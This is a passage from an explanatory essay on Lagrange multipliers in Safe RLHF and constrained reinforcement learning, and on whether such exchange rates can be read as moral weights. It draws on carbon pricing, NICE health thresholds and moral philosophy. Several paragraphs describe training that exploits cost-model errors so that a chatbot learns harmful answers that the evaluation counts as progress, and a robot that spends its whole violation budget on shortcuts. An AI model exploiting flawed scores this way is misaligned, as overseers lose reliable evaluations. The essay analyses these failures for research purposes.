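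The practical complaint has more support. One of Pandit and colleagues' test prompts asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The answer is harmless and recommends calling a locksmith, but the *Safe RLHF* cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own classifier gave it 0.05. They attribute such errors to the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words. *Safe RLHF* reports that its cost models for the second and third rounds gave about one in seven test answers a cost with the wrong sign. Pandit and colleagues also report that people preferred their chatbot in about 60% of comparisons, but that chatbot had both a new cost model and a new penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

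### An exchange rate between two learned scores

In all these methods, λ sets the exchange rate between two predictions of human judgement. If λ is 3, one unit on the harm scale counts as much as three units on the helpfulness scale. Both units are log-odds that annotators will choose one response over another, so the exchange rate depends on how consistently the annotators choose.

In the two-answer example, the helpfulness gap of 2 means that annotators find the harmful answer more helpful in 88% of comparisons. If a less careful group of annotators picked it in only 73%, the gap would fall to 1 and the multiplier at a budget of 0.25 would fall from 3.10 to 2.10, even though the answers, the harm and the budget had not changed.

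The units can also change between rounds. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models for each round, and from the second round they added a term that shrinks large scores, so a λ of 1 in the first round is a different exchange rate from a λ of 1 in the third. The budget has a related problem if the cost model learns only from comparisons, without safety labels to set the zero point. Comparisons fix only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a budget of −4 has no meaning outside that model.

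Training can also exploit errors in the scores. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the released *Safe RLHF* reward and cost models both to train its chatbots and to evaluate them. If the cost model wrongly scores some harmful answer as safe, training can make the chatbot more likely to give that answer, and this will appear as progress in the evaluation.

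As an independent check, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the answers that their Llama system chose with λ set to 0, 0.6 (its calibrated value) and 2. The learned scores changed a great deal across these settings, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities, so its ratings can't show a trade-off between them. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned scores.

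That reply explains why the ratings might miss a real effect, but it doesn't show that there was one. The learned models in their evaluation come from the *Safe RLHF* family and were trained on the same kind of annotation as the models that chose the answers. Human ratings would help settle the question. Until then, a λ* of 0.6 is good evidence about the trade-off between two scoring models but much weaker evidence about the trade-off between helping people and harming them.

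### What remains after training

In ordinary constrained training, developers use λ to shape a chatbot's parameters, then release the network without λ. Someone who also has the reference model, both scoring models and β could estimate λ from the closed form, because β times the change in an answer's log-odds should equal the reward gap minus λ times the cost gap. In the two-answer example at a budget of 0.25, the odds of the harmful answer fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so its log-odds change by −1.10. This equals 2 − λ, so λ is 3.10. A real network only approximates the formula, and outsiders rarely have all four inputs.

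Inference-time methods keep λ in the running system as a number that an operator can read and change. This makes the exchange rate easier to audit but also easier to remove, because setting λ to zero restores the most helpful answers, including harmful ones.

Researchers can also measure exchange rates in a finished model by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many forced choices between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and calculated how much of one good the models would trade for another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o placed a lower value on lives in the United States than on lives in China, and a lower value on lives in China than on lives in Pakistan. These rates come from the model's choices between outcomes, not from a limit on its own answers, and developers may not have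 set any of them on purpose.

The two kinds of rate differ even for the same two answers. The model trained to a budget of 0.25 gives the harmless answer three times as often as the harmful one, so a utility fitted to its choices would put the harmless answer 1.10 ahead. That gap is the net effect of the reward, the multiplier and the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model had given the harmful answer three times as often as the harmless one, the same budget would have needed a λ of 4.20. The final choices would be identical, so the multiplier can't be inferred from choices alone.

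No developer of a major commercial chatbot appears to have published a multiplier from the training of a deployed model, and it is unclear how many use adaptive multipliers. Dai and colleagues say that the approach in Meta's Llama 2 requires manually adjusting the weights between rewards and costs. The published figures come mostly from academic teams. *Safe RLHF* gives its starting values for λ (1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds), the step sizes, the budgets and the first-round curve. Du and colleagues show the path of λ and tests of the cost threshold in an appendix, and Chittepu and colleagues publish the full table of multipliers by budget.

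## Whether a multiplier can be read as a moral weight

A multiplier reflects its developer's view of how bad a violation is only if the developer chose the budget in a particular way. If more developers published their multipliers, people would be tempted to read them all as statements of value. For example, a city councillor who learned that the three-route robot had settled at λ = 6 might conclude that its maker considers one violation as bad as losing six units of reward.

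### The case for the reading

Anyone who lets a system break a rule for gain accepts some rate of exchange, even if they never calculate it. Economists argue, for example, that if a road authority buys a crash barrier for £2 million that should prevent one death, but refuses one that would do the same for £12 million, it values preventing a death at somewhere between those sums. They call such a figure the value of a statistical life. Many people dislike the idea, but once the authority has stated its figure, critics can ask why it is so low, or why the railways use a different one.

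*UK carbon markets* (2014) applies the argument to climate policy. Every policy decision puts an implicit value on carbon, and an explicit value makes decisions more consistent and easier to scrutinise.

The gain from consistency can be large. Suppose a company runs the three-route robot in two districts, with a budget of 0.25 violations per trip in the north and 1 in the south, and a violation does the same harm in both. The multiplier is 6 in the north and 4/3 in the south. One trip in each district brings a total return of about 15.17, with 1.25 violations. If the company loosened the northern budget to 0.5 and tightened the southern one to 0.36, the total return would stay the same and violations would fall to 0.86, almost a third fewer. The company might keep its present budgets because it thinks doubling violations in the north would be unfair to residents there, but it would then have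 to justify the extra 0.39 violations.

Refusing to trade also implies a rate, or at least a lower limit on one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) models a dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic man who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour of waiting, and his next delivery is two hours away, so he has an 84% chance of dying if he never steals. If he steals at once, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, because the insulin may not be enough for him and Carla may need it herself. A planner that refuses to steal therefore acts as if one theft were at least as bad as an additional 0.34 expected deaths. Someone who thinks theft is simply forbidden will reject this description, but refusing still adds 0.34 expected deaths.

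### How a budget reveals a weight

Suppose the designer of the three-route robot thinks that each violation is as bad as losing m units of reward. The best budget for that designer is the one that maximises

V(d) − m × d

where V(d) is the best return within budget d. The designer should keep loosening the budget while the slope of the frontier is above m, and stop when it falls below. With m = 3, that means a budget of 0.5, because the slope is 6 up to that point and 4/3 beyond it. With m = 8, the best budget is zero. A budget of 0.25 is best only if m is exactly 6.

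If the designer knew the frontier and set the budget by weighing harm against reward, the λ of 6 is the designer's moral weight. Few budgets are set this way. Designers rarely know the frontier before training, and Spoor and colleagues remarked that cost limits are often arbitrary. A designer who picked 0.25 because it sounded strict would also get a λ of 6, without having any view on how to weigh a violation against reward.

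### Difficulty and importance

Even a carefully chosen budget goes out of date, because λ depends on how hard it is to comply. Suppose the city resurfaces route C, the one without violations, so that it earns 7 instead of 5. Route B now earns only one unit more than C for its 0.5 violations, so at a budget of 0.25, λ drops from 6 to 2. It drops even though the people on route B are as frightened as before and nobody has changed their mind about how much that matters.

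A trivial rule can have a large multiplier for the same reason. A rule against leaving tyre marks on the town square would have one if the square were the only quick way across town. The rule against deliberately running people over is the most important rule a delivery robot has, but it would have a multiplier of zero for almost any such robot, since running people over doesn't help to deliver parcels. In Craftax, the multiplier for the rule against striking first was near zero for a similar reason. Adam Smith noticed something similar about market prices in 1776, which were low for water and high for diamonds even though water is essential and diamonds are not.

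This objection rules out reading λ as a measure of importance, but λ is still useful for checking a budget. Suppose a designer weighed a violation at 6 units of reward and set the budget at 0.25. After the resurfacing, the frontier's slope is never more than 2, so by the designer's own weight the best budget is zero. With that budget the robot would earn 7, which is more than the 6.5 it earned within budget before the road improved. If the designer leaves the budget at 0.25, the robot will keep frightening people for two units of reward per violation, a third of the least that the designer previously thought could justify one. The designer may have a good reason to keep the budget, but the drop in λ is a reason to review it.

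A multiplier of zero is also worth checking, because the limit may be looser than it needs to be. If the limit is 3 violations per trip and the robot commits 2, the multiplier is zero and the designer could lower the limit to 2 without losing any reward. The lower limit wouldn't prevent any violations now, but it would stop the robot from committing a third if a new way of breaking the rule increased its reward.

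### Two prices for a tonne of carbon

To check a budget in this way, the designer needs a figure for the harm that doesn't come from λ. British climate policy has used both a harm estimate of this kind and a figure that corresponds to a multiplier. According to the UK government's *Carbon valuation*, officials began to include a "shadow price of carbon" in their cost-benefit analyses in December 2007. Although "shadow price" usually means a multiplier, DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) explains that this figure came from the Stern Review's estimates of the damage a tonne of emissions does over its lifetime (the social cost of carbon). DECC, then the energy and climate department, replaced it with the cost of the cuts needed to reach the country's emissions targets, which corresponds to a multiplier with the emissions target as the budget.

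*Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* (Watkiss, 2009) gives a reason for the change. The government had not based its targets on the damage cost, so using that cost to choose policies risked missing or overshooting the targets. The three-route robot has the same problem at a budget of 0.25. A penalty equal to the harm lets it exceed the budget if the harm is 3 and leaves the budget unused if the harm is 8.

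Helm (2009), in *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, says that the right carbon price is the cost of the cuts if the question is how to meet a target as cheaply as possible, while the damage cost is relevant to economic efficiency. Economists at the UK environment department, Defra, had likewise expected damage estimates to remain important for setting targets after a switch away from damage-based prices. If moral constraints are treated the same way, the harm of frightening a pedestrian should inform the choice of budget, and λ is the multiplier needed to enforce that budget.

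The new approach also set two prices for a tonne of carbon until 2030. *UK carbon markets* describes one value for emissions covered by carbon trading and another for the rest, because the two sectors had different targets. A tonne from a power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car, so the gap between the prices can't have reflected a difference in harm. The same source notes that the damage cost, the abatement cost and the market price would be equal under certain conditions, but that the evidence was too uncertain and there was no comprehensive international deal.

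According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025), the government still uses abatement costs to value carbon, partly because estimates of the damage are so uncertain. Developers may find a multiplier attractive for the same reason, since a limit on violations is easier to agree on than a value for each one. But if they set a limit because the harm was too difficult to estimate, they can't then cite λ as evidence of that harm.

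### The price of a year of health

Health spending in England has an official exchange rate and an estimated shadow price, and the two differ. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines to fund, comparing each medicine's cost with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it provides. One QALY is a year of life in full health. NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for two decades and is now £25,000 to £35,000.

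The NHS has a limited budget, so money for a new medicine comes out of other care. The shadow price of the budget is the health that one more pound would buy, though researchers usually quote its inverse, in pounds per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated this at about £13,000 per QALY, using differences in spending and death rates between parts of England. At that rate, a medicine accepted at £30,000 per QALY displaces about 2.3 QALYs of other care for each one it provides. The data were from around 2008 and prices have risen since, so the current gap between the two figures is uncertain.

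Nobody derived the new threshold from an estimate like this one. NICE says the increase aims to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, and expects it to allow three to five more medicines or uses a year. The newsletter occamresearch, in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, attributes the increase to a trade deal with the United States rather than a review of what the NHS would have to give up. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold themselves.

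Other parts of the official rate are explicit moral judgements. NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for medicines for ultra-rare diseases because they are difficult to develop for so few patients, and it can accept a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities. A shadow price includes no such judgements because it measures only the health that the displaced spending would have produced.

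The NHS had an official rate for years before it had a good estimate of its shadow price, whereas a developer who uses dual ascent has a shadow price in the log and often no official rate to compare it with. If the developer had stated in advance that a violation was worth 3 units of reward, a λ that settled at 6 would mean that the budget was stricter than this judgement implied.

### Rules that are not for trading

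Some philosophers would object to stating any exchange rate. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, meaning that they limit what a person may do rather than set a goal of minimizing violations. On his view, nobody may violate one person's rights to prevent several violations of other people's.

The cost in constrained reinforcement learning is a total, so a robot within its budget may cross the pedestrian zone whenever the trip earns enough reward. Even a robot trained only to minimize violations may break the rule once today to avoid breaking it twice tomorrow, whereas a side constraint would forbid today's violation too. A budget of zero, if some policy can meet it, comes closest to Nozick's idea of a side constraint. At that budget λ can take any value above a minimum, so it doesn't determine a single exchange rate.

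Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options have no common measure, so neither is better and yet they are not equally good. One sign is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it the better of the two. Ruth Chang has since argued that people can still compare such options, which she describes as "on a par". A multiplier is compatible with neither view. At λ = 6, routes B and C are worth exactly the same, and adding 0.01 to the return of route B would make it the better choice on every trip. A person who finds it hard to choose between a fast trip that may frighten a pedestrian and a slow one that won't would hardly be swayed by such a small change.

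A designer who agrees with Raz or Chang could state a range of acceptable rates, such as 3 to 10 units per violation, and question the budget only if λ settles outside it. The original rate of 6 is within this range, but the rate of 2 after the resurfacing is below it.

Raz also held that some commitments consist partly in refusing to make certain comparisons, so that a person who would put a price on a friendship is not really a friend. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested whether people react as this idea predicts. Their 228 participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or on equipment and salaries. Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7. The average was 1.5 when the director saved Johnny after a quick and easy decision, but 3.4 when he saved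 Johnny after long and difficult thought. Outrage was highest, at 5.7, when he chose the hospital's other needs after long thought.

In another version, the director had one liver and two dying boys, and the effect of long thought was reversed. Average outrage was 3.2 after a difficult decision and 4.4 after an easy one. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between two sacred values, like this one, a tragic trade-off, and the choice between Johnny and the money a taboo trade-off. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe a related idea from Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, that of "protected values", which resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones.

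On this evidence, people would probably resent a developer who spent weeks working out how many delivery minutes a frightened pedestrian is worth. They might react differently if the robot carried defibrillators and its reward counted lives saved, because both sides of the exchange would be sacred. An exchange rate between two moral rules (such as keeping out of the pedestrian zone and keeping a wheelchair ramp clear) is also closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one.

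Outrage doesn't prove that a trade is wrong, however. In a separate experiment with students from political groups, Tetlock and colleagues found strong objections to buying and selling organs, votes and adoption rights among liberals, conservatives and socialists, but hardly any among libertarians. They also caution that people's choices may not match the values they declare sacred. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody has redescribed it as routine or tragic. Developers can make a trade sound routine by calling λ "the balance between safety and efficiency", but this is harder if they publish λ as minutes per frightened pedestrian.

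A more direct reply to the objection is that a budget on expected cost already permits trades. With a budget of 0.25, the robot frightens somebody on a quarter of trips on average, and training maximizes the reward it gets in return. Deleting λ from the log, or using a method that never computes it, would not change how often pedestrians are frightened. So anyone who finds a multiplier of 6 offensive has the same reason to object to the budget of 0.25.

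Svegliato and colleagues say that combining the task and an ethical theory in a single reward leads to "incommensurable conversions." They instead keep the two in separate parts of the program, which makes the design easier to understand. In their version of divine command theory, this also prevents the car from trading one for the other. In the version with duties and a tolerance, it doesn't, and whether the car makes the trade depends on the tolerance.

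A policy trained under a violation budget will use all of it if doing so increases reward, even if the designer meant the budget only as an allowance for accidents. Suppose faulty sensors cause 0.05 violations per trip whichever route the robot takes, and the designer sets the budget at 0.15 to be safe. The robot will use the remaining 0.10 to take shortcuts that increase its reward. To allow only for accidents, the designer has to train a policy purely to minimise violations and set the budget at the violation rate that policy reaches.

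Randomness raises a further objection, which also applies to the budget. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. If the designer of the three-route robot agrees, the λ of 6 is the exchange rate for a random mix of routes B and C, which the designer has ruled out.

### Who gains when a rule binds

A positive price doesn't imply that anybody benefits from the reward the system gives up, as Hu and Chen (2019) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They study classifiers, programs that sort people into two categories, such as those who get a loan and those who don't. Their fairness rule sets a limit, the tolerance, on how strongly a classifier's scores may vary with social group. The rule's multiplier is its shadow price, measured in the learner's loss, which penalizes errors and decisions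 made by a narrow margin.

Hu and Chen then examine how a stricter tolerance affects the people whom the program sorts. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Small changes in the tolerance raise the learner's loss without altering anybody's decision. Larger changes alter decisions, but some people lose a favourable decision without anybody else gaining one. In their test on census records, with women and men as the groups, some stricter tolerances left both groups worse off than looser ones.

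If a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and a new rule limits the gap in approval rates to five percentage points, the lender could comply by approving 45 women. It could also approve only 44 men and 39 women, and might do so if the seven extra rejections lowered its profits less than the five extra loans would. The rule would then have a positive multiplier, even though both groups would get fewer loans.

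The multiplier on the fairness rule measures only how changing the rule's tolerance affects the learner's objective, so Hu and Chen use a different set of multipliers to trace the effects on people. Their training method gives each person in the data a separate multiplier, which is zero when the program classifies that person correctly with room to spare and at its maximum when the program gets the person wrong. As the tolerance changes, each person's multiplier moves in straight-line segments, which lets Hu and Chen find the exact point at which someone's decision changes.

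Hu and Chen's measure of welfare is narrow. It counts a loan that the borrower can't repay as a benefit, and it leaves out the value that people may place on equal treatment for its own sake. They acknowledge that it doesn't capture every reason for limiting inequality. Their result still applies to the delivery robot. If the constraint counts only crossings of the pedestrian zone, a tight limit may send the robot down an alley outside the zone, where it frightens just as many people. The multiplier would be positive and the robot would earn less reward, but people would be no safer.

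Hu and Chen also try to infer moral weights directly from decisions. They prove that for any set of decisions, there are welfare weights under which a social planner would consider those decisions optimal. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much that person gains from the favourable decision. But for yes-or-no decisions, this makes gain times weight the same for everybody. The planner is then indifferent about who receives the loans, and the same weights would fit any other choice of the same number of people. Because such weights always exist, finding them is no evidence that anybody holds the values they describe.

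### Auditing budgets and ranking duties

A settled λ, converted to raw units, is good evidence in an audit of budgets. An auditor can use it to show that a company gives up more reward to prevent a violation in one district than in another, that a budget has become too loose since compliance got easier, or that a budget doesn't match a stated value. In each case the auditor compares two figures for the same kind of violation and has separate grounds for thinking the harm is the same.

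Multipliers also help to compare designs, as long as they are reported with the returns. Suppose that, at a violation budget of 0.25, a fast design earns a return of 6.5 with a multiplier of 6, and a cautious design earns 6 with a multiplier of 1. The fast design is better under the present limit. If the city banned violations and both multipliers stayed constant as the budget fell to zero, the fast design would earn 5 and the cautious one 5.75. A city that expects to tighten its limit that far should therefore prefer the cautious design. The low multiplier alone wouldn't make that design more ethical, because a robot that is bad at finding shortcuts that raise its return also gives up little by obeying.

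Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document a system's moral requirements and their limitations for its owners, for example that a car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife. This document could also include the budget, the reason for choosing it, and how much reward would be gained by loosening it slightly, in plain units.

λ can't rank duties. In the four-route example, the exchange rate between zone and ramp violations moved from 5:4 to 4:3 when the designer loosened the budgets, although neither duty had become more or less important. The ratio would reveal the designer's own ranking only if the designer had set both budgets by weighing the two harms against the same reward, with the frontier in view.

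Methods that do rank duties take the ranking from people. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen and colleagues have the designer give each norm a number for its "force", and the order of those numbers determines the weights. The trolley scenario has two norms, one against pushing a bystander and one for minimising deaths. A third norm ranked above both would get a weight of 20,200. If the norm against pushing ranks first, diverting the trolley has the lowest penalty, and three people die. If minimising deaths ranks first, pushing the bystander has the lowest penalty, and one person dies. The tracks, the people and the training method are the same in both cases.

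Kolker and colleagues are wary of putting harms on a numerical scale. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they say doesn't match intuition. Their planner instead lets a system's owners, its regulators or the people it affects rank moral theories, with ties allowed, and compares actions by the arguments for and against each one.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) addresses a similar problem in training agents that give some credence to several moral theories. Adding up the theories' scores gives too much influence to whichever theory uses the smaller unit. One of the paper's remedies divides each theory's scores by their spread across the available actions. If two theories have equal credence and their scores have spreads of 10 and 2, one point on the second theory's scale counts as much as five on the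 first's. The spreads depend on which actions are available, so this exchange rate, like λ, can change with the situation even if the moral theories stay the same. Ecoffet and Lehman note that methods for finding the efficient trade-offs between several objectives still leave open which trade-off to deploy.
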